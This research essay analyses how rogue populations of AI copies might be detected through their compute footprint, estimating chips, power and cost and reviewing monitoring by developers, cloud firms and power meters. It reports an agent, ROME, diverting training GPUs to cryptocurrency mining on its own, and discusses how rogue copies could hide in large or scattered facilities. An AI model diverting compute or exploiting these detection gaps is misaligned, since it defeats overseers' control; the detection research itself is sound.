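# Detecting rogue AI computing among ordinary AI inference

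## Inference, AI copies and the idea of watching computing power

Building and running AI systems takes chips, electricity, network traffic and money. The parts of this resource use that an observer could detect are called the compute footprint. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using this footprint to learn who is building or running powerful AI systems. One possible target is a rogue AI population, meaning many running copies of AI models that act together outside the control of the people entitled to direct them. If such a population needs many copies to be dangerous, it also needs many chips, and someone might find it by looking for those chips.

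Rogue AI computing is hard to detect because most AI computing already goes to running finished models for ordinary customers, and a rogue copy does the same kind of arithmetic as a customer's chatbot. The question is whether a large rogue population would still stand out.

AI copies are likely to be numerous because AI labor can multiply faster than human labor. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* points out that chipmakers can double the number of AI chips in a year, while nobody can double the human population that quickly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, includes the number of copies in his definition of "powerful AI". The resources used to train such a model could later run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. Amodei then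 asks what a hostile group of this size could do.

A few AI copies could also do great harm, though, by designing a pathogen or a computer virus, and they would leave almost no trace in computing use. Watching computing power is a way to look for threats that involve many copies, and the rest of the argument concerns those threats.

### What a running copy is

During training, computers process a very large body of data and adjust a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes them one at a time.

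Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes how inference works for Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results in a cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second, called decoding, they generate the reply token by token, fetching the weights from memory again at each step. The weights fill 500 gigabytes at the precision Epoch AI assumes. Fetching them once takes a little under a millisecond, so a 1,000-token reply requires about 870 milliseconds of fetching.

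One fetch can serve every conversation in progress, however, and providers exploit this by grouping requests into batches. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI's simplified model puts the time to finish a batch of B requests at roughly

max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds.

The left-hand term is the time spent moving data, and the right-hand term is the time spent on arithmetic. The rack takes about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for a single request, and about 1.3 seconds to write 870,000 tokens for 870 requests. Beyond about 870 requests, arithmetic becomes the limit, and larger batches only make users wait longer. Real racks do worse than this; Epoch AI cut its estimate of a rack's output from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000 after fitting the model to benchmark data. Longer inputs also reduce the largest useful batch, from about 870 requests to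 130 at 25,000 tokens of input, which is closer to how AI agents work.

Many copies of an AI can share one set of weights loaded on one set of chips. That set can handle hundreds of conversations at once, each with its own cache, task and tools. This matters for detection because the hardware needed does not grow in proportion to the number of copies. A group that sets up its own machines has to pay for enough chips to hold the model before the first copy runs. Each further copy then needs little extra computing power until the batch fills up. A copy that runs on a server already busy with customers adds only that small extra load.

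### Why regulators took an interest in chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out why computing power looked like a good handle on AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to call back. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues credited them with four useful properties:

- **Detectable.** Large AI systems need big, power-hungry buildings. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, the Nvidia model that was then standard for AI work, would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking.
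- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, or can simply unplug it.
- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.
- **Made by few suppliers.** One company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips.

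All four describe hardware and reveal much less about what it is doing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that finding a data center does not identify the models inside it. To identify them, the owner has to monitor the machines and report on them, which raises privacy problems.

In their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues also recognized that inference already dominated AI computing. They cited Google's estimate that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2019 to 2021, and estimates of 80 to 90% from Nvidia and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. They still based their case on development, and above all on large training runs, because a frontier training run occupied thousands of chips together and was hard to miss, while a single copy of the finished model might need only a few dozen. Thieves could also steal the weights and run them anywhere. Sastry and colleagues concluded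 that regulators could not reliably find every deployment of a model and should therefore start where the model is made. Anyone who now hopes to find rogue copies by their computing is working on the part of the problem where they thought their approach was weaker.

More computing in training reliably gives a more capable model. More computing in deployment usually means more users and more effect on the world, but in the same paper Sastry and colleagues called this relationship less clear-cut, because some users and some single outputs are far more dangerous than others. They still thought that computing data could show who holds the largest inference capacity. That information is useful in the search for a rogue population, which would appear as an unexplained concentration of running copies rather than as one bad answer.

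In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes compute governance to date as "a governance of training", with legal thresholds based on the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it. Ansari argues that this fits the technology less and less well. Developers now make models more capable at inference by letting them reason for longer, sampling many answers, and giving them tools and memory. They also compress models to fit on consumer hardware, which moves some inference out of large data centers.

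### Five places where rogue copies could run

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a set of tests called RepliBench around four things an AI agent would need to do to replicate on its own: obtain its weights, get itself running on new machines, acquire money or computing power for further copies, and keep its access to those machines. Parts of this have happened in tests. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model, following instructions, copied itself to another server. It also quotes an outside security expert who knew of no case of this outside tests.

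Who might notice depends mostly on who controls the machine, and on that basis there are five places to consider.

Rogue copies might never leave the developer's own cluster. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk calls this "persistent rogue internal deployment" and treats it separately from a model that escapes and operates elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists both among the nine pathways in its review of the report. The developer controls the chips, the software that assigns work to them, the logs and the security staff, and it is close to being the only party that could notice rogue copies. An outsider might measure the power and network traffic entering the building, but would struggle to pick out a few rogue copies in a cluster full of legitimate copies of the same model.

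**Rented cloud machines.** The cloud company owns the hardware and can switch it off, while the customer decides what to run. Because this arrangement is common, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates the computing that AI developers use separately from the computing they own. The cloud company knows the account, the payments, and how many chips the customer rents and for how long. Proposals for identity checks on cloud customers build on that knowledge, but Ansari observes that such checks suit large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. Inference, by contrast, arrives as large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

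An intruder could run AI copies on hijacked hardware. Sastry and colleagues were fairly unconcerned about this, arguing that owners can detect hackers by monitoring energy and computing use, then easily expel them. That is reasonable for a well-run data center but less so for a neglected server, and people are already looking for such servers. *InferD* (2026) presents a decoy that imitates an exposed model server without running any model, and records what visitors request. Most requests named openly available models, many small enough for consumer hardware, which suggests that the visitors wanted cheap inference wherever they could get it. However, the decoy imitated software that people use for small models, which partly explains the pattern. The requests also don't show that any visitor was a rogue AI.

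When chips are privately owned, their owner may be the rogue group's human accomplice, or a front for it, and then no insider has a reason to report it. Outsiders have only purchase records, electricity use and network traffic to go on. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how open sources could reveal AI systems outside human control, found that the traces visible from outside shrink as a system moves from the cloud to local machines. A large private installation would still need power and cooling, but the same number of chips spread over many small sites would be harder to detect.

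An agent can run as a light program on an everyday computer and send each step of its reasoning to a commercial model provider. The model runs on the provider's chips, so the agent needs no AI chips of its own and a chip count would miss it. The provider can still see the account, the bills and the volume of requests, and the owner of the calling computer can see the program and its connections. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for such programs, tested on a single Windows laptop with test programs that kept open both a connection to a real provider and a command shell. Bollinger and colleagues call the small group of frontier providers the "inference chokepoint" and rate it the most reliable structural detection point now available. Their evidence is a literature review and 14 expert interviews. They say that nobody has validated their framework against a real incident, because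 they knew of no confirmed one as of June 2026.

### Honest operators and hiding operators

Most of the technical research on monitoring AI computing comes from a different problem, verifying treaties. An operator (often called the "prover" in technical papers) runs the machines, and an outside verifier checks what the machines are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want methods that work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. The operator declares its work, and the verifier checks that the declared work is true and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centers.

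In the model that *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyzes, the verifier trusts one instrument, a power meter outside the chip, and assumes that some other check has confirmed that the declared work ran. The operator controls everything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, likewise set out to detect training "without trusting the operator".

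Rogue AI is often different because the owners of the computers want to find it. The developer whose cluster hosts an unauthorized deployment, the cloud company with a fraudulent customer and the firm with a hijacked server are all victims. They can check their logs against what they meant to run, and shut machines down.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a small case of this kind involving ROME, an AI agent trained on Alibaba Cloud servers. The cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. ROME's developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside break-in. When the violations recurred, the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own system records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted some of the team's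 graphics chips to mining, and the model's logs showed that it had started the steps itself, though no task had called for them.

This case involved one agent in training, far from a population, but it was a real diversion of computing power. An honest operator traced it to its source using records that no outside verifier would have held. The first clue came from network traffic, not from the training curves. A meter on the building might well have shown nothing odd, since the chips were supposed to be busy.

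Whether the operator is honest affects how to read nearly every result on detection. A method that works against a lying operator should also work with an honest one, but the reverse does not follow. Fifteen of the twenty inference-stage mechanisms that Ansari reviewed use technology already in commercial use, but Ansari warns that they are ready only if the deployer cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state. Even an honest operator's logs may be unreliable, because a rogue AI inside the system might tamper with them. The ROME team lists log manipulation among the behaviors it wants to train out of its agents.

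The scheme by Baker and colleagues is also a poor match in scale, because they designed it for uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They concede that frontier AI may be dangerous at smaller scales, and that smaller deployments could fall within the error margins of physical sensors such as power meters. If a rogue population ran below that scale on privately owned chips controlled by an accomplice, neither an honest operator's logs nor a treaty inspector's instruments would cover it.

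## How much computing a dangerous AI population needs, and how much surrounds it

Baker and colleagues designed their treaty scheme for thousands of chips running for months. Whether a rogue population would reach that scale depends on how many copies it has, how fast they write, and how much text one chip can produce:

chips = copies × tokens per second per copy ÷ tokens per second per chip

Take 10,000 copies, each writing 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as roughly the slowest pace users will accept. Together they write 350,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 produces an estimated 400,000, or about 5,600 per chip, so 63 chips are enough. The whole population fits in one rack. (The rack can carry far more copies than the 870 requests in the earlier batch example, because each of those requests got hundreds of tokens a second.)

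### From copies to chips, power and money

One rack is a low estimate, because it assumes 8,000 tokens of input per request. Coding agents average around 25,000, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. A chip's output drops steeply as inputs get longer. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that together they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs, and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

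These chips are usually compared with others in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. In Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data, each Nvidia B200 or B300 processor, the kind inside those racks, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's disclosures imply that each H100-equivalent takes roughly 1.1 kilowatts of data-center capacity, including cooling and everything else in the building. The company ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The chips' power ratings are consistent with this figure. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, newer chips use less power per unit of computing, and a site draws roughly twice what its chips are rated for.

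Renting computing power costs about $1.80 an hour per H100-equivalent, judging by OpenAI's spending in 2025. Press reports put its cloud spending that year at $16 billion. Its fleet grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the year, averaging about a million, so each cost about $16,000 for the year. Owning is cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the full cost of owning and running a GB200 at $2.21 an hour, which is under 90 cents an hour per H100-equivalent.

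With these conversions, a million copies writing 35 tokens a second each would need roughly the following:

| Input per request | Copies per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents | Power | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 67 | 15,000 | 16 megawatts | $240 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 20 | 50,000 | 55 megawatts | $800 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 1.7 | 600,000 | 660 megawatts | $9.6 billion |

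Every row has the same number of copies, but the computing they need varies fortyfold. A claim about how much computing "a million AIs" would need is therefore nearly meaningless unless we know what the AIs are doing.

Other factors could change these numbers. Epoch AI's model assumes that each request starts from scratch, whereas a working agent repeatedly returns to the same material and can reuse stored results. *AgentX InferenceXv3* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes an agentic coding benchmark in which over 95% of the input is already in the cache. With that much reuse, the bottom row would be too high. But the leading commercial models are probably bigger than Kimi K2.6, and a bigger model needs more chips per copy. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is considerably bigger.

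The computing needed also depends on how fast the copies run. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. At 10 to 100 times human speed, Amodei's copies would therefore write 80 to 800 tokens a second, up to 24 times the pace in the table. Faster copies also need smaller batches, which lowers each chip's total output, so the number of chips needed rises more than in proportion to speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use only 6% of its computing to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. This assumes large gains in efficiency and chips built specially for inference.

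The formula underestimates the number of chips a very small population needs, because even one copy needs enough chips to hold the model in memory. Kimi K2.6 needs three chips with about 186 gigabytes of memory each, even though one copy would use only a tiny fraction of one chip's arithmetic capacity.

Counting copies is also a poor way to measure how much work gets done. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to count "digital workers" instead, where one worker is the amount of AI activity that matches one human's working day on tasks AI can do. It estimated that OpenAI had an inference capacity of about 480,000 H100-equivalents and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a human's working day amounts to 240,000 tokens of thought, that output equals about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and on that basis the figure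 falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100-equivalent, with a very wide 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million workers.

A later estimate is lower. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series, Jason Li calculates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. If world capacity keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 125 million H100-equivalents by then, or between 0.7 and 4 for each frontier agent. The worked example below uses one H100-equivalent per copy, which is a fair round number for a capable agent with a long memory but much too high for simpler work.

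### The world's AI computing

World capacity figures are all estimates, because chipmakers do not consistently publish what they sell. Epoch AI builds its totals from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% intervals run about 1.5-fold in either direction. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the first version of that count, 15 million. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives 17.1 million. By May, Epoch AI put cumulative sales to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents.

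Fewer chips were running than had been sold, because installation takes time. Epoch AI accounts for this delay by using earlier sales figures. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

Epoch AI estimated the often-quoted growth rate of 3.3-fold a year by fitting a trend to quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes the surge of 2023, when the H100 first sold in volume. Since 2024, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the growth in capacity over the latest year. If capacity grows at that rate in 2026, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will become around 50 million by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, but recent shipments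 are consistent with growth on that scale. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, which is more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The customs records behind Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages suggest that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The buildings are harder to locate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, which draws on satellite images and permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. It does not yet cover the other 56%, though that computing is not secret.

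The companies using the chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing each developer used in December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6 million, probably less than half of what was running. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its cloud customers, which Epoch AI thinks adds around 25% to OpenAI's total.

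The share of this computing that goes to inference is unclear. The estimates of 60 to 90% that Sastry and colleagues collected came from individual companies. At OpenAI, research and training took about half of the computing in 2025 and more than half in 2024. There is no comparably recent figure for the whole world. The computing that surrounds a rogue population therefore includes a large amount of training and experimentation as well as customers' requests, in a mix that differs between companies.

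Token counts are another way to measure the background. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View of about 5 billion a second for all providers. Google's figure very likely includes the tokens that models read as well as those they write. If the 5 billion does too, and models read eight tokens for each one they write, then models worldwide write about 560 million tokens a second. A million rogue copies, each writing 35 tokens a second, would add 35 million, or about 6%.

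With short inputs, those million copies would use only 0.09% of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The two percentages differ so much because chips do much besides write text, and because Epoch AI's modeled chips could write far more short-input text than users currently request. A provider that counts tokens would see a much larger rogue share than an inspector who counts chips.

### How quickly the share shrinks

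At one H100-equivalent per copy, 10,000 copies take up about 0.06% of 17.1 million, and a million copies take up about 6%. Now let world capacity grow 3.3-fold a year, and let the computing needed per copy, at a fixed level of ability, fall sixfold a year. The sixfold rate is an assumption made for this example. Multiplied together, the two rates shrink the rogue share about twentyfold a year:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
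|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity, H100-equivalents | 17.1 million | 56 million | 186 million |
| Needed for 10,000 copies | 10,000 (0.06%) | 1,700 (0.003%) | 280 (0.00015%) |
| Needed for 1 million copies | 1,000,000 (6%) | 170,000 (0.3%) | 28,000 (0.015%) |

With the more recent figure of 2.5 instead of 3.3, the share would fall fifteenfold a year. The conclusion depends much more on the sixfold rate, because without it the share would fall only about threefold a year.

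Newer hardware would supply part of a sixfold gain. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because new chips have improved most in the things agents need, such as memory. Each H100-equivalent can therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Smaller models and better software would have to supply the remaining factor of 3.4.

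Falling prices don't directly show how quickly the number of chips needed is falling. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, in Epoch AI's series, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. But prices also reflect the provider's profit margin, competition between providers, and what chips cost to buy. Chips alone have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Prices can also rise without chips becoming less capable. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, during a shortage. The 13-fold decline therefore helps estimate what a rogue group would pay if it bought tokens from a provider, but not how many chips an inspector would find.

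Longer inputs increase the computing each copy needs. Lengthening the input from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts a chip's output twelvefold, which would cancel more than a year of improvement at the sixfold annual rate. That rate also assumes a copy of fixed ability. If only the newest models are dangerous, the computing each copy needs may not fall at all, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to make models larger or have them generate longer reasoning.

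### Why a small share can still be visible

A population with a small share of the world's AI computing is not necessarily undetectable. Nobody could find rogue copies today by subtracting the world's known uses from the total. A million copies would use a million H100-equivalents at one each, but between 4 and 8 million had been sold and were perhaps not yet running at the end of 2025, and the estimate of total sales is uncertain by several million. Even a 6% share would be smaller than the error in such a worldwide count, so shrinking it to 0.015% would make the copies little harder to find by this method.

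Detection happens at a particular building, in a particular customer's account or on one company's network, where the absolute size of a rogue population's computing often matters more than its share of the world's computing. In the last column of the table, a million copies still need 28,000 H100-equivalents and about 30 megawatts. That is larger than the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues used as an example of something too large to hide. A rogue group that housed its copies in a separate building would be as conspicuous in a world with 186 million H100-equivalents as in a world with 17 million, provided someone was looking at large new buildings.

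Dilution is a more serious problem when the copies are mixed in with legitimate work. Copies using 28,000 H100-equivalents would take up 9% of the 300,000 in Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI built and agreed to rent to Anthropic. A larger site would hide them better. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, as fast as the long-run trend for the world.

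How much the rogue AI's share of the computing matters depends on what the observer knows. A cloud company that can see each account separately compares a suspicious customer with that customer's own history and with others of a similar size, not with the entire data center. An honest developer has its own job records, as the ROME team did. But a smaller share is harder to find for someone who has only an outside meter and the building's total. Separately, more legitimate users bring more false alarms.

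### A fixed amount of computing or a fixed share

The dilution table assumes that the number of copies needed for danger stays the same while the world's computing grows. This is reasonable for some harms. Designing a pathogen, for example, takes a certain amount of work, regardless of how much AI other people are running. This is a fixed-amount requirement. As models become more efficient, meeting it takes less computing, and its share of the world's computing falls even faster because the total is growing.

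To cause other harms, a rogue population must compete with opponents who also run AI, so its computing power matters relative to theirs. If it tries to break into computer networks, defenders use AI to find and repair weaknesses. It faces similar opposition if it tries to win a research race, control markets or defeat an army. Efficiency gains cancel out if both sides get them, and the rogue population must keep growing along with its opponents. If it needed 5% of the world's AI computing, that would have been about 850,000 H100-equivalents out of 17.1 million. A year later, after 3.3-fold growth in the world total, the same share would be 2.8 million, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

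A fixed share could still be a small one, though. The world's chips are not all defending anything. Suppose defenders devote 1% of the world's AI computing to a contest, and the attacker needs one chip for every ten of theirs because it can choose where to strike. The attacker then needs 0.1% of the total:

0.1 × 0.01 × 17.1 million ≈ 17,000 H100-equivalents

The following year it would need 56,000. It becomes easier to find as its footprint grows, but it starts out small enough to fit inside one large customer's account. Both fractions in this example are invented. Nobody has measured either one for cyberattacks, let alone for a war, and the usefulness of compute monitoring against this kind of threat depends heavily on them.

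Model quality also affects the contest. A population without access to the leading companies' models would have to use openly available ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open model performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If computing can make up for quality at the assumed sixfold rate, an attacker with that lag would need two and a half to three times as many chips, which is hardly enough to decide the contest. A population that had stolen a frontier model would not have this handicap.

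### How many copies danger takes

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives one reason to expect small rogue populations. He considers how Amodei's estimate of millions of copies would change if developers improved models mainly by letting them do more computing on each task. If computing per task rises a hundredfold, the company can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips as it could if the improvement had come from training. In the footprint formula, this means each copy writes many more tokens for the same piece of work.

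Someone who stole a model's weights would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for inference, which would make up most of the bill at large scale. Ord concludes that stolen and open models would be worth less, and that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they replace. This helps detection, because dangerous work would use more computing per copy.

But Ord also expects that a shift toward inference would make it harder for governments to track frontier AI by watching the largest data centers. Training works best with chips close together in one data center, while inference can run in many places. A rogue population might then need more chips in total but have fewer of them at any one site.

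Ord's argument is strongest for new abilities and weakens as they age. At the sixfold rate assumed earlier, a hundredfold increase in computing per task would disappear in about two and a half years. Developers can also remove the increase deliberately. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go by letting a model search thousands of positions for each move, then training the model to make those better moves without searching. Repeating the cycle produced a player that needed much less search for the same strength. If language-model developers do something similar, they need the extra computing only once, during training, and every copy can then do the task with less.

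Rogue AIs might also be shut out of most chips. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing and have strong reasons to keep intruders off it. If they succeeded completely, a rogue population would have to run on the other 29%, or about 5 million of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Legitimate users already want most of that capacity, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were bidding for whatever they could find. Renting enough for a million copies, at one H100-equivalent each, would cost about $16 billion a year at 2025 rates, as much as OpenAI spent on cloud computing that year.

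Exclusion looks decisive against a population that needs a fixed and substantial share of the world's computing. To get 5% of the total, the population would have to take about a sixth of all computing outside the five companies. Exclusion is much less effective if the population needs a fixed amount. One percent of the remaining 5 million H100-equivalents is 50,000, which can run a million copies with 25,000-token inputs, according to the earlier table. Shutting rogue copies out of most chips therefore limits how large a population can grow, but still leaves room for one that many people would consider large.

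Others expect dangerous inference to end up on machines too small for anyone to monitor. Ansari's point about compressed models on consumer hardware suggests the same. Sastry and colleagues thought a single copy of a frontier model might need a few dozen chips. At the assumed sixfold rate, something that needs 36 chips now would need one in two years. Jason Li similarly estimates that the same memory could hold at most 171 million frontier agents, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

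The weak point in this argument is the word "dangerous", which can mean two things. If it means having a fixed level of ability, dangerous AI will eventually run on small machines, where no system for watching large data centers will catch it. If it means being well ahead of the defenders, AI on small machines won't qualify, because the defenders will always have newer models. Each meaning could fit different threats. An old model that can help design a pathogen can still do so after better models exist, unless defenders have used the time to build something that stops pathogens. An old model's methods for breaking into networks become less useful as soon as people fix the weaknesses it knows about.

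The broadest disagreement is over whether AI copies would need a civilization-sized population to be dangerous. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that how much human-level AI would change the world depends chiefly on the number of copies. With only a few, the world would be "virtually unchanged" at first, while a hundred million copies as productive as typical American workers would be like doubling the United States workforce. This argument is persuasive about the economy, where output depends on how much work gets done, but less so about catastrophe, because a group that wants to do harm needs only enough labor for that particular harm. Some harms may take the work of a few dozen skilled people.

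In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could run into limits on how well they can divide up a problem, coordinate, and combine their results. A million copies working on one weapon design could therefore be far less than a hundred times as effective as ten thousand. This would make a huge, easily seen population somewhat less threatening and give a rogue group less reason to grow that large.

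Even a few copies of an AI can use a lot of computing. Ord notes that users can use a thousand times the normal amount of inference on one hard problem, and that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model. A few copies working on a very hard scientific question could therefore temporarily use as many chips as a large population doing routine work. Monitors would do better to look for unexplained chip use over time than to count copies.

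Other threats need few copies and little computing for each. A thousand copies with 25,000-token inputs would need about 50 H100-equivalents, or around 20 of Nvidia's newer chips. These would fill less than a third of one rack, draw about 55 kilowatts and rent for about $800,000 a year. Plenty of ordinary companies rent that much computing, so size alone would not reveal such a group. Detection would have to rely on what the machines are doing or who is paying for them.

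## What power meters and chip counters reveal about a workload

The electricity a chip uses depends on the work it is doing and changes from moment to moment. Workload classification means inferring the type of a computation from measurements such as power use. Some researchers use a power meter that belongs to the verifier, while others read the counters in which each chip records its own power draw, temperature and memory use. These methods recognize training well, but a rogue population can do all its work by inference.

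### Why training leaves a rhythm

A large training run spreads its data over thousands of chips and repeats the same cycle again and again:

1. Each chip runs its share of the data through the model to get the model's outputs.
2. The chip works backward from the errors in those outputs to calculate how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first step.
3. The chips send one another their results and combine them, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.
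4. The chips update the weights and start on the next batch of data.

In the first two steps the chips do arithmetic at close to full power. In the third they mostly wait for the network, and their power draw falls. No chip can start the next cycle until the slowest one finishes, so power draw rises and falls on all the chips together. Kimpson and colleagues use a model of training based on published measurements, in which a cycle lasts about 0.7 to 2 seconds. In that model, the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80% of the cycle, and power drops by about 30% in the low-power phase.

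Real machines show the same pattern. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) presents a power recording of eight servers training a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, an open model. The recording shows a square wave, with regular drops on all eight servers at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, the fluctuations became more pronounced as more servers took part. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the largest clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing for 100,000 H100 chips at 67 megawatts and gives a wider range of cycle lengths, from one second to tens of seconds.

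Grid operators might see the largest jobs on their own instruments. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that when one training job runs at several sites, every site's power draw follows the same cycle. But swings this large also cause problems for the grid, so engineers are developing equipment to smooth them. That equipment could weaken the signal at an outside meter even if nobody meant to hide anything. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips.

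### Why inference usually leaves none

Inference has a high-power and a low-power phase too. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, report that a chip draws 80 to 90% of its rated maximum power during prefill, when it processes the input, and 40 to 60% during decoding, when it generates the reply. If a server handled requests in fixed groups, its power readings would visibly alternate between the two phases. Modern servers instead use continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave the batch at every step, so a chip may be processing one customer's question while generating answers to thirty others. *AGFT* (2025), which compares the two arrangements, shows that continuous batching blends the phases into a constantly fluctuating high draw, so chip readings no longer show which phase is under way.

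Wilkins and colleagues measured servers with A100 and H100 chips and found that power closely followed the number of requests in progress, jumping when a request arrived and falling when one finished. Since customers send requests whenever they like, the jumps come at irregular intervals.

The difference grows when many chips share a meter. Suppose each of N chips swings by *a* watts. The total then swings by roughly

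N × *a* if the chips move together, or √N × *a* if they move independently,

because independent ups and downs mostly cancel. With 10,000 chips, the synchronized swing is 100 times larger. On a single A100, where there are no other chips to wait for, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle moved a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. The rhythm is strong at a large site because thousands of chips keep time with each other.

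Wilkins and colleagues simulated the opposite case, a site with 240 inference servers handling requests modeled on a day of real traffic from Microsoft's cloud. The standard deviation of power was 58% of the average for one server and 13% for the whole site. Most of the site's variation came from the daily rise and fall in demand. The simulation assumed that requests reached the servers largely independently. If requests were more correlated, the servers' power fluctuations would cancel out less.

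Inference sometimes draws power in a regular cycle. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded servers that always had the same number of requests in progress. The requests started together and finished at similar times, so the power draw followed a repeating pattern. Large offline jobs, such as running a model through a long list of test questions, may do the same. Kimpson and colleagues tested their classifiers on five simulated loads that were not training but had a regular cycle, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts. The classifiers labeled each load as training at least 97% of the time. An outside meter detects a regular schedule, and training is the most common reason for one at a large AI site, but not the only one.

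### Three tests of workload classification

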